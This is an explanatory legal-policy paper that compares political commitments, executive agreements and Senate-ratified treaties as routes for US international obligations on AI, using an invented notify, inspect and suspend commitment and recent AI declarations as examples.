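# Executive agreements, political commitments and Senate ratification for US AI obligations

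## The legal forms open to the United States

A president can make a promise to another government by issuing a joint statement that has political weight but no legal force, concluding a binding agreement without a two-thirds vote of the Senate, or asking the Senate to approve a treaty. These forms differ in who must approve them domestically, what obligations the United States takes on, and how easily a later president can withdraw.

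American officials have already used the lightest form, a non-binding instrument, for artificial intelligence. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a Congressional Research Service review of the legal grounds that the State Department gives for international promises, lists the multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as one such instrument. The Senate's two-thirds vote looks like the obvious obstacle to a stricter AI promise with deadlines and inspections, but whether it is decisive depends on how much of such a promise the other legal forms can support.

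### Two meanings of "treaty"

In international law, a treaty is any agreement that governments intend to be legally binding. Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines the term as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol, a memorandum or an exchange of letters can qualify. American usage is narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) explains that a binding agreement that never went to the Senate is called an "executive agreement" in American usage, although it is still a treaty under international law.

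The two meanings exist because international law and US law deal with different problems. International law addresses whether a country has consented, and largely leaves each country to decide who may give that consent. The framers of the Constitution were deciding who could give it for the United States. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, their draft of August 1787 gave the treaty power to the Senate alone. Some delegates wanted to give it to the executive and others to the whole legislature, while small-state delegates favored the Senate because every state had an equal say there. The compromise gave the power to the president "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", and the delegates then added the two-thirds requirement. They had a precedent for a high threshold, since treaties under the Continental Congress had needed the approval of nine of the thirteen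 states.

Justia's annotated commentary, *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*, points out that the framers also used the words "agreement" and "compact" elsewhere in the Constitution without explaining how these differ from a treaty. Even American law does not always use "treaty" in the narrow sense. In a 1912 case, the Supreme Court read the word, in a statute about appeals, to include a trade agreement that the Senate had never approved (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). It is simplest to use "treaty" only in the narrow American sense and to call the wider class "binding agreements".

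### An invented AI commitment

A single example makes the forms easier to compare. Suppose that the United States and one other government promise the following. If AI systems do more than a stated share of the AI research at a covered company, each government will:

- (a) notify the other within 72 hours;
- (b) admit inspectors;
- (c) suspend training runs above a compute limit.

This commitment is invented. A "covered company" is one that the text names or describes. A training run is the computation that produces a new AI model, and the compute limit caps the processing that one run may use. Crossing the stated share triggers the three duties. These are conditional obligations, meaning that they are in the text from the start but apply only once triggered.

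A government that would refuse to halt training now may accept a duty to halt it later, in circumstances that it regards as dangerous, because it gives up little unless those circumstances arise. Settling the terms early also spares both sides a negotiation during an emergency, when AI-driven research might be moving faster than diplomats can. The weakness is that the duty begins to constrain a government when it has most reason to escape it.

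Promises of this kind are familiar from defence. In 1969 the Senate passed a resolution on "national commitments", which it defined to include a promise to help a foreign country with armed force "either immediately or upon the happening of certain events". The senators held that such a commitment could come only from joint action by the executive and legislative branches, through a treaty or legislation. The resolution had no legal effect, as Mulligan notes, but it shows that senators wanted Congress involved even when a promise would take effect later.

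### Who must agree

A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding under international law. The executive branch can make one alone. The more significant of these promises are known in law as qualifying non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service found that in all the justifications the State Department published for them through July 2026, the department relied only on the president's authority under Article II of the Constitution. Non-binding commitments can still matter. For example, the 1975 Helsinki Accords, a political commitment that 35 nations signed during the Cold War, dealt with borders and human rights.

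Intention separates a political commitment from a binding agreement. Under the federal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), State Department lawyers look to the substance of a text, whatever its title. Vague wording, such as the rules' example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", usually suggests that the parties did not mean to create a legal duty. A one-sided pledge, such as a president's offer of money to earthquake victims abroad, is not an international agreement either, because an agreement needs at least two parties. The AI commitment has two parties, a 72-hour deadline and a numerical limit, so it is precise enough to be binding, but whether it is binding would depend on what the two governments intended.

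An executive agreement is a binding agreement that the United States concludes without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The three kinds differ in where the president's authority comes from.

A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers and does not need the approval of the Senate or of Congress as a whole. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), the manual that governs State Department practice, allows such agreements on any subject within the president's constitutional authority, as long as they are consistent with valid acts of Congress. One example is the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The extent of this power is unsettled, and the courts have said little about it.

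A congressional-executive agreement is authorised by an ordinary Act of Congress, which normally needs a majority in each house and the president's signature. Congress can act before the negotiation or after it. In 1792 it authorised the postmaster general to arrange exchanges of mail with foreign postmasters, and in 2020 it approved a finished trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Under the State Department's manual, there is also a version in which an agreement can go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval within a set time.

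The president can also conclude an executive agreement under an earlier treaty to which the Senate has consented, provided that treaty's terms authorise the later agreement. The State Department has cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, together with the statute that implements it, as authority for agreements on checking how well laboratories analyse chemical samples. The AI commitment could take this route only if an existing treaty covered its subject, and people sometimes dispute whether a treaty authorises a particular agreement.

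A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", which gives the Senate's advice and consent and empowers the president to ratify the treaty. The president may still choose not to. The State Department weighs eight listed factors, including congressional preference, when considering which agreements should go to the Senate.

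All four binding forms bind the United States as a country, so a new administration inherits the obligations. They bind the other government in the same way. Whether companies are bound is a separate question, and the source of much of the confusion about "binding" AI promises.

### Binding, enforceable, lasting

People who call an international promise "binding" may mean that it binds states to each other, that US courts can enforce it, or that the next president cannot drop it. A promise can be binding in one of these senses but not the others.

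An executive agreement binds the United States under international law as fully as a treaty does. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969; online copy by Trans-Lex) requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but its courts and executive branch generally accept it as a statement of customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty. One witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate disagreed in important respects. If a president concluded the AI commitment as an executive agreement and Congress refused to pass a law that inspections required, the United States would still be in breach.

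Domestic law determines whether American courts can enforce an international agreement. Judges can apply self-executing provisions without a further Act of Congress. Other provisions bind the United States internationally, but courts cannot enforce them on their own. Where courts can apply an agreement, its form affects its rank. Mulligan reports that treaties, congressional-executive agreements and agreements made under an earlier treaty have the same rank as federal statutes, so the later one prevails if they conflict. A sole executive agreement can override state law, but courts have held that a federal statute prevails over it on matters that the Constitution expressly gives to Congress.

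Under the AI commitment, federal officials can notify a foreign government themselves if they know what is happening inside the company. But letting inspectors into private premises or stopping a private training run requires power over the company, which a promise between two governments does not automatically give them.

Observers broadly agree that the president can abandon a political commitment or a sole executive agreement without anyone's approval. The statute authorising a congressional-executive agreement may set terms for leaving it. Where it sets none, the Justice Department's view is that the president can withdraw alone, though some scholars disagree, at least for trade agreements. Presidents have routinely ended treaties without a vote of Congress or the Senate since the middle of the twentieth century, and the courts have declined to stop them. Leaving a treaty is therefore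 easier than entering one, which takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president who ignored an agreement still in force, instead of withdrawing under its terms, would put the United States in breach.

Because the three questions are separate, a promise can be strong on one without being strong on the others. Congress could write duties (a) to (c) into a statute even if the two governments had exchanged only a political commitment. Companies in the United States would then face an enforceable rule that a later president could not repeal alone, but the United States would still owe the other government nothing under international law. Conversely, a ratified treaty could bind the United States under international law but contain an inspection clause that no American judge could apply.

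### How often each form appears

Treaties were the most common form of US international agreement in the country's early decades, but scholars put them at less than 7 percent of agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Justia reproduces older counts, which show that the United States entered into 60 treaties and 27 published executive agreements in its first half-century. Between 1940 and 1989, the same counts show 759 treaties and 13,016 published executive agreements, making treaties about 5.5 percent of the total for that period.

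These figures count every agreement equally, whatever its importance. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles estimated that the NATO treaty alone had led to about 10,000 executive agreements, and told senators, "Every time we open a new privy, we have to have an executive agreement." Treaties have remained the usual choice for mutual defence, extradition, human rights and arms control. Of these, arms control is probably the most similar to a promise to suspend AI training runs.

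Treaties make up a low share of US international agreements, but presidents have usually relied on statutes passed by Congress, not on their own authority alone, when they avoided the Senate's two-thirds vote. Of the executive agreements concluded between 1946 and 1972, 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on a treaty, and only 5.5 percent solely on the president's own authority. Statutes were still the most common basis in the reports that the State Department had published by July 2026.

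All of these counts cover only binding agreements, so they leave out political commitments. That is a large omission if, as Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and many of the most consequential recent US agreements have been non-binding in whole or in significant part.

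| Form | Who must agree in the United States | Binding between states? | Enforceable in US courts? | Can the next president drop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president | No | No, unless Congress legislates separately | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, within constitutional powers | Yes | Sometimes; generally yields to federal statutes in Congress's field | Yes |
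| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and Congress, by ordinary legislation | Yes | Yes, if self-executing or if Congress implements it | Disputed; the statute may set limits |
| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | The president, using consent that the Senate gave to the parent treaty | Yes | Yes, if self-executing or if Congress implements it | Depends on the parent treaty and any Senate conditions |
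| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Yes, if self-executing or if Congress implements it | In practice yes; the Supreme Court has not settled the point |

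## Choosing the form for an AI commitment

Before signing the AI commitment, US officials would have to decide whether to make it binding. Agencies don't need specific permission from the State Department to conclude a non-binding instrument, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. For a binding agreement, the agency must first send the department a draft and an explanation of its legal basis. This is the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 department circular. Officials also use it to choose between a treaty and an executive agreement.

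The State Department's manual lists the eight factors that officials weigh, but does not rank them. Officials use them only to choose among forms that the Constitution already permits, so the factors do not expand the president's powers. If the right form is in doubt, the department's treaty lawyers consider the question, consult congressional leaders where appropriate, and can refer a dispute to the secretary of state. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers think the factors leave the department substantial discretion.

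### The eight factors

Officials consider how far an agreement involves commitments or risks that affect the nation as a whole. A promise to send a warning within 72 hours hardly affects the whole nation, but a promise to halt the largest training runs at leading companies does, because the country could lose income and perhaps a technical lead over governments outside the agreement. This is a reason to ask the Senate or Congress to approve the suspension duty.

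They also consider whether the agreement is meant to affect state laws. The AI commitment does not mention the states, but inspections could conflict with state laws, such as one that protects trade secrets. If the negotiators want to override such laws, a treaty or an Act of Congress gives them a firmer legal basis than the president's authority alone.

The need for further legislation probably matters more. Notification may need none, but inspection and suspension would probably need a statute because they require power over private companies. This tends to weigh against a treaty. Bodansky (2015) points out in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* that when an agreement needs implementing legislation or money, the House must act as well as the Senate. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the commitment and implement it in the same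 Act.

The precedent for an AI commitment depends on which past US agreements count as similar. The earlier US text on military AI was non-binding. By contrast, a State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. The Justice Department quotes this in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), a legal opinion for the National Security Council.

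Congress's preference also matters, although the House and Senate have different interests. Mulligan reports that the Senate, when consenting to several arms control treaties, declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American arms only as treaties. Lawyers for the House concluded in 1985 that Congress could approve an arms accord by ordinary legislation, which would give the House a vote.

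The degree of formality also matters. A 72-hour deadline, a numerical limit and foreign inspectors all suit a formal text. The other government may also prefer a formal text, since most countries have a single procedure for entering binding agreements, which usually involves their parliament.

One factor in choosing the form combines an agreement's duration, the need for speed, and whether the agreement is routine or short-term. Two American-Soviet arms agreements of May 1972 show how this factor can work. The first limited defences against ballistic missiles and was meant to last. The second, the Interim Agreement, froze parts of each side's offensive arsenal for five years while the two governments negotiated something permanent. The State Department (1972) recommended that President Nixon send the first to the Senate as a treaty, and described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope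 and time". Congress approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house. A compute limit for AI could be out of date within a few years, and the trigger could be close when the governments sign. Both considerations weigh against the slower treaty process.

General international practice, the remaining factor, offers little guidance, because governments have hardly any experience of binding limits on AI training.

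### The statutory limit on arms agreements

The eight factors leave the choice to officials, but Congress has restricted that choice for arms agreements. Section 2573(b), in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, forbids any step that would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its armed forces or armaments to a militarily significant degree, unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorises the step through "further affirmative legislation". The rule dates from 1961 and applied to cuts and caps of any size until Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994.

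The section therefore bars a president from acting alone but leaves both the Senate and the majority route open. It may have a gap, because the prohibition covers action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", and a president who relied only on constitutional powers could claim not to be acting under any Act. The rule's history weighs against that argument. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) says Congress intended to prevent presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own, although the text then read "any other law" rather than "any other Act".

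The White House had asked those lawyers only whether an interim promise broke the rule. Nixon and the Soviet leadership had agreed to respect the two 1972 agreements until both sides completed their approval. The lawyers thought this promise did not break the rule, mainly because Nixon was asking Congress for its approval, though they conceded that there was a "technical argument" against their view. By the same reasoning, a president could probably observe the AI commitment for a short time while Congress considered it, even if the training cap counted as an arms limit.

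Political commitments fall outside section 2573(b) because they do not "obligate" the United States. In 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe and dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and neither sought legislative approval. In *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, Bunn and Rhinelander (1997) call these measures dramatic achievements, but note that either side could change its mind more easily and that such measures usually come without monitoring. A senior Pentagon official later reported that Russia had made far less progress than the United States and probably still had about ten times as many of these weapons.

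### Whether a training cap is an arms limit

Section 2573(b) would apply to the AI commitment only if a cap on training limits the "Armed Forces or armaments of the United States". On a narrow reading, the cap does not, because a commercial AI model is not a weapon and a private company is not part of the armed forces. Section 2576 of the same law, on information for arms control policy, supports this reading because it lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. Congress evidently knew how to include such technology, but did not do so in section 2573(b).

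A 1994 executive agreement with Russia is also a useful precedent. In it, the United States promised not to use its reactors at Hanford and Savannah River to make plutonium for weapons again. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that this did not oblige either country to reduce or limit its arms, even though plutonium is a basic ingredient of nuclear weapons. The computing power used to train a general-purpose AI model is further removed from any particular weapon.

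The broad reading depends on what the most capable models can do. If the armed forces rely on commercial models to plan operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's software, a cap on training limits a military capability, whoever owns the computers. The U.S. Code also defines "arms control" to include inspection and verification, so an agreement with inspectors resembles those the 1961 law addressed. But the prohibition depends on the word "armaments", and the wide definition of "arms control" does not change its meaning.

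The narrow reading seems stronger for a cap on purely commercial training. It is weaker if the covered companies build models under military contracts, and it probably fails if the cap extends to the military's own systems. Negotiators could reduce this doubt by exempting military systems, but the other government might then suspect that the United States would move its largest training runs into the exempt category.

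Whether the cap counts as an arms limit affects the president's options less than it might appear to. If it does, the president needs approval from the Senate or Congress. If it does not, the president still needs a statute, existing or new, that lets the government stop a company's training run.

### Whether a majority vote can replace two-thirds of the Senate

Section 2573(b) treats treaties and legislation equally, but scholars disagree about whether the Constitution does. The debate began in the 1940s and revived in the 1990s, when the United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement through a congressional-executive agreement. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, enough to pass a law but short of the two-thirds majority required for a treaty.

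In 1995, Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that developments in the World War II era changed the accepted understanding of the Constitution and made the congressional-executive agreement a complete alternative to a treaty. Laurence Tribe replied that the Treaty Clause provides the only way to approve significant international agreements. The main question is whether long practice can change what the Constitution permits without a formal amendment. Tribe's opponents can also point out that the clause does not explicitly make its procedure the only one.

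In 2001, John Yoo took a position between these two, arguing that a majority of both houses is enough for subjects within Congress's listed powers, such as foreign commerce, but that agreements outside those powers, including those on human rights, military alliances and arms control, must be treaties. Oona Hathaway argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that congressional-executive agreements could and should replace treaties for nearly everything. Bodansky draws on her work to explain that the framers wanted the two-thirds rule to prevent treaties that favoured one region of the country over another. That concern has little obvious connection with AI.

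Yoo's distinction would matter most for the AI commitment. If the commitment regulates companies that trade across borders, it falls under commerce and needs only a majority vote. If it counts as arms control, he would require a treaty, even though section 2573(b) would allow an Act of Congress.

The Justice Department took the wider view in a 1996 opinion, which concluded that Congress could authorise the president to modify even an arms control treaty by executive agreement. The opinion relied partly on Congress's powers over war and defence. It cited Congress's joint resolution ending the war with Germany in 1921, after the Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, and inferred that a body able to make peace could also authorise agreements that help to keep it. The opinion acknowledged Tribe's disagreement, and its conclusion gives more flexibility to the executive branch, whose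 lawyers wrote it. It still indicates what a president's own lawyers would probably advise.

Courts have not settled the matter, largely because they rarely reach it, as challengers often cannot meet the requirements for bringing a case. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sued, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of form was a "political question" for the elected branches to decide. The Supreme Court has never directly addressed whether congressional-executive agreements are constitutional.

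A constitutional mistake in approving an agreement would also be unlikely to release the United States from its promise. Bodansky explains that under international law, a country can use a breach of its own approval rules to get out of an agreement only if the breach was "manifest", and the limits of the president's power are too uncertain to meet that standard.

Senators can also defend their role by bargaining over other treaties. In 1997, as part of a deal to get a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Clinton administration agreed to send the Senate two agreements on missile defence. Senators could put similar pressure on a president who tried to conclude the AI commitment without them.

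### How negotiators wrote the Paris Agreement around the Senate

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows how the prospect of a Senate vote can shape an agreement even if the Senate never votes on it. The Senate had approved the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992, but a new climate treaty had little chance of approval. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Paris climate conference* (2015) predicted that it would be "dead on arrival".

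American negotiators responded by separating procedure from substance. In October 2014 the US climate envoy, Todd Stern, proposed a legal duty to submit a schedule for reducing emissions, with binding rules on reporting and review, but the content of the schedule would not be binding. According to Bodansky's study, the president would be on fairly firm legal ground in accepting procedural duties that built on the 1992 convention and that the government could carry out under existing law. Binding emissions limits or new financial commitments would weigh in favour of seeking approval from the Senate or Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise judged that a duty merely to announce a target would not be onerous enough to require the Senate's consent.

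Even the Paris Agreement's title reflected American law. *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code* (Wirth 2016) reports that governments had understood for years that calling the text a "protocol" would complicate US participation. In October 2015, the State Department assured the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was not seeking legally binding emissions targets.

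The plan nearly failed on 12 December 2015, because the final draft of article 4(4) provided that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by undertaking economy-wide emission reduction targets. In a binding agreement, "shall" creates a duty, whereas "should" expresses an expectation. The US delegation held up adoption until "should" replaced "shall", and Secretary of State John Kerry said that the United States could not support the text otherwise. Diplomats described the "shall" as a typographical error.

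The drawback was that the Paris Agreement, though binding as a whole, did not oblige the United States under international law to keep its most important promise, which was to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. The European Union and Norway, by contrast, had described their own targets as legally binding.

Wirth argues that preferring non-binding terms may also have made the commitment much less durable. That is harder to establish, because a president can leave a binding agreement too, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. But a binding target would at least have forced a president who disliked it to withdraw formally or violate the agreement.

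The law may not have required such a soft text. Before the conference, Wirth (2015) argued that existing domestic authority might allow the president to accept even binding emissions cuts as an executive agreement. But a 2016 Heritage Foundation paper, which Mulligan cites, argued that the Paris Agreement was a treaty and needed the Senate's consent despite the changes.

### Matching the three duties to a form

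The method that negotiators used in Paris can be applied to the AI commitment, whose three duties make very different demands on American law.

An executive agreement suits a commitment to notify. The United States and the Soviet Union used executive agreements, which no legislature approved, to set up their emergency hot line in 1963 and to agree in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. But each government controlled its own missiles, while the AI trigger depends on information held by a company. The president can safely promise to pass on what the government knows, but a promise to find out what share of research AI systems perform may need a statute that compels companies to report it. AI also has no parent treaty comparable to the 1992 climate convention, so the president would have less existing authority to rely on.

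Either a political commitment or a binding executive agreement could provide for inspections. The 1986 Stockholm Accord was a political commitment, but it provided for on-site inspections of military activities in Europe. President Reagan wanted it to be both non-binding and verifiable. In the 1990s, binding executive agreements on the purchase of uranium from Russian weapons allowed Russian observers at the American sites that processed it.

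These examples show that foreign inspections do not always require a treaty. But the inspections in Europe covered the governments' own armed forces, and the uranium inspections were part of a sale the governments had arranged. If an AI company admitted inspectors voluntarily, a political commitment or executive agreement could be enough. For compulsory inspections, a congressional-executive agreement seems more suitable, with the power to inspect written into the Act that approves it.

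The case for a vote in Congress is strongest for suspension, which affects the whole nation, may count as an arms limit, and requires power over private companies. In 1972 the Justice Department advised that Nixon could halt work on missile projects by cancelling government contracts, but a president has no contract to cancel when a company pays for its own training run. A congressional-executive agreement would deal with approval and domestic enforcement together. A treaty would satisfy Tribe and Yoo, and would follow the Senate's stated preference if the suspension counts as arms control. Even then, Congress would probably still have to pass a law to make companies stop.

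If the governments put all three duties in one binding text, the suspension duty would determine the form of the whole text, so the early-warning system would also have to wait for Congress. They could avoid the delay by writing "should" instead of "shall" in the suspension clause, as in the Paris Agreement. But the United States could then ignore the clause without breaking international law, even when the other government most wanted it to suspend.

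The governments could instead use separate instruments, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Notification could begin immediately under an executive agreement while Congress considered inspection and suspension. The other government might object to sharing sensitive information in return for a suspension that Congress could reject. To reassure it, the negotiators could make the notification agreement expire unless both countries approved inspection and suspension by a fixed date.

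## Making a non-binding political commitment

The two governments could sign any part of the AI commitment as a political commitment without waiting for Congress. They would still need to draft it carefully, because lawyers look mainly at the wording to judge whether governments meant to be legally bound. If the wording is ambiguous, one government may think it has signed a statement of intent while the other thinks the commitment is legally binding.

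### How drafters keep a text non-binding

The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators on wording. The title should not contain "treaty" or "agreement". "Memorandum of Understanding" is common, but using it doesn't establish that a document is non-binding, because the United States considers some of its memoranda binding. Drafters should call the signatories "Participants", not "Parties", and write that they "intend to" or "expect to" do something, avoiding "shall", "agree" and "undertake". The text should come "into operation" instead of entering into force.

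The guidance recommends leaving out the word "will", even though it sounds softer than "shall". American lawyers do not assume that a promise containing "will" is non-binding, and other governments may read the word differently.

The lawyers also discourage some treaty-drafting habits, such as a closing line that begins "Done at" or a clause declaring two language versions equally authentic. They suggest including an express disclaimer where appropriate, and want both sides to confirm during the negotiation that the text creates no obligations under international law.

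Whether a document is legally binding still depends on what the governments intended, as another State Department paper, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, confirms. No single word in the text is enough to make it binding or non-binding.

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain signed on 18 September 2025, follows most of this advice. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies. On AI, the governments intend to run joint research programmes and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. Their two testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, are to work on better ways to measure what models can do.

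| Element | Wording typical of a binding text | Wording the State Department prefers | Technology Prosperity Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | "Parties" | "Participants" | "Participants" |
| Promised action | "shall", "agree", "undertake" | "should", "intend to", "expect to" | "intend to" |
| Start | "entry into force" | "is to come into operation" | "becomes operative" |
| Closing line | "Done at" | No such formula | "Signed at Chequers" |
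| Legal effect | No disclaimer | A disclaimer where useful | A disclaimer of "any legally binding obligations" |

The closing line resembles the treaty formula that the guidance discourages, but the disclaimer removes any doubt it might cause. The disclaimer is also broader than the one the guidance suggests, because it rules out all binding obligations, not only those under international law. This matters because a deal between governments can also be a contract under national law. Völkerrechtsblog's *Memoranda of Misunderstandings Part II* describes a set of inter-American guidelines that separate treaties, political commitments and contracts for this reason.

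Even the exit clause avoids creating a duty. Either government may discontinue the deal by written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, they "expect" it to end 180 days after the notice, a period that a treaty would make compulsory.

### The AI commitment in both styles

Duty (a) of the AI commitment, the 72-hour notification, could read as follows in a binding agreement:

> If AI systems perform more than the stated share of the AI research at a covered company, the Party in whose territory that research takes place shall notify the other Party within 72 hours. This Agreement shall enter into force on signature.

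The same promise as a political commitment could read:

> If AI systems perform more than the stated share of the AI research at a covered company, the Participant in whose territory that research takes place intends to notify the other Participant within 72 hours. This Memorandum is to come into operation on signature. It creates no legally binding obligations.

A political commitment can be as exact as a treaty, with the same trigger and deadline, and officials can plan around it in the same way. But lawyers often take precision as a sign that governments meant to be bound, so it is more important to state that a commitment is not legally binding when its terms are exact.

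Suppose negotiators mix binding and non-binding language. They call the text a memorandum of understanding but write that "the Parties agree that each government will notify the other within 72 hours", and they forget the disclaimer that the text is not legally binding. If the United States misses the deadline, its officials may cite the title as evidence that it made no legal commitment, while the other government cites "Parties" and "agree" and claims a breach of international law. If the State Department's lawyers decided that the text was binding, the agency that signed it should have gone through the Circular 175 procedure first.

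### How loose wording creates doubt

Officials sometimes describe a text as binding even after it has been carefully drafted not to be. The Technology Prosperity Deal lists full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028 among the areas where the US and UK governments expect to collaborate. But the White House press release for the signing, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, said the deal "commits the UK to achieve" this and called the whole text an "agreement". The deal's disclaimer that it is not legally binding almost certainly outweighs a press release. Without the disclaimer, a lawyer could have cited the release as evidence of what the American side thought it had obtained.

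The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of 9 November 2026, is less carefully worded. It came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held with other leaders and AI companies. In the full text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "commit" to a framework for cooperation and "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, with no disclaimer.

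An American lawyer would probably classify the Paris Call as non-binding. Companies signed it alongside governments, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) only states, state agencies and intergovernmental organisations can be parties to an international agreement. Many of the promises are also loosely worded. For example, developers are to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text doesn't state that it is non-binding, so readers have to infer this from the context, and one added sentence would have made it clear.

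### What the United States has joined and refused

In February 2023, the US State Department proposed a political commitment on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at a summit organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, the first version contained twelve sets of best practices, including rigorous testing, steps to reduce unintended bias, and the use of AI in line with international law.

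No other state had publicly endorsed the declaration when that note went to press. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. The number had risen to 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted the endorsing states' first meeting. The version they had endorsed contains ten measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

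The declaration's wording is soft throughout. For example, states "should take appropriate measures" to ensure responsible development and use, according to the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department has since reported to Congress a multilateral "Political Understanding" with an otherwise identical title. This may be a successor or the same text under another name, but either way the executive branch has kept the commitment non-binding.

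The United States seems to have chosen a non-binding commitment mainly because it did not want a treaty, rather than because it expected to lose a Senate vote. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, but the United States opposed one. American officials argued that existing international law already covered these weapons. The non-binding approach also left armed forces more freedom to use AI.

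The US response to the civilian summits fits the same explanation. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. A year later, it endorsed the next summit's declaration in New Delhi. Neither text needed a Senate vote, so the different decisions most likely reflect what the governments were asked to support.

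The New Delhi declaration committed governments to very little. In the version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), they mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives that they describe as voluntary. On security, they mention industry-led voluntary measures and policies that "enable innovation". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Few governments therefore had a reason to stay out, and the embassy lists 87 countries, including China and Russia as well as the United States, together with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

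The Paris Call of November 2026 asked for more. The United States did not sign it, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, counted six.

Three American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the declaration and so accepted promises that their own government had not. They promised, for example, to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training. This comes close to duty (c) of the AI commitment, but it covers only the ability to shut a model down and names no event that would oblige a company to do so. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc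 points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

The United States does join political texts on AI when they serve its aims. In the same month, it and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). However, it has resisted international oversight. In September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask the G20, a forum of major economies, not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026).

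The Senate could still have an indirect influence. Other governments may propose soft texts because they expect any American treaty to fail in the Senate, as negotiators did on climate change in 2015. That would explain why these texts are non-binding, but not why the United States still refused some of them.

### The Manchester Compact

The next text to test the American position may be a British one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister wanted to use Britain's turn at the head of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he gave it a name, the "Manchester Compact". The governments have yet to draft it, and Britain has so far published only four aims, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

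- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

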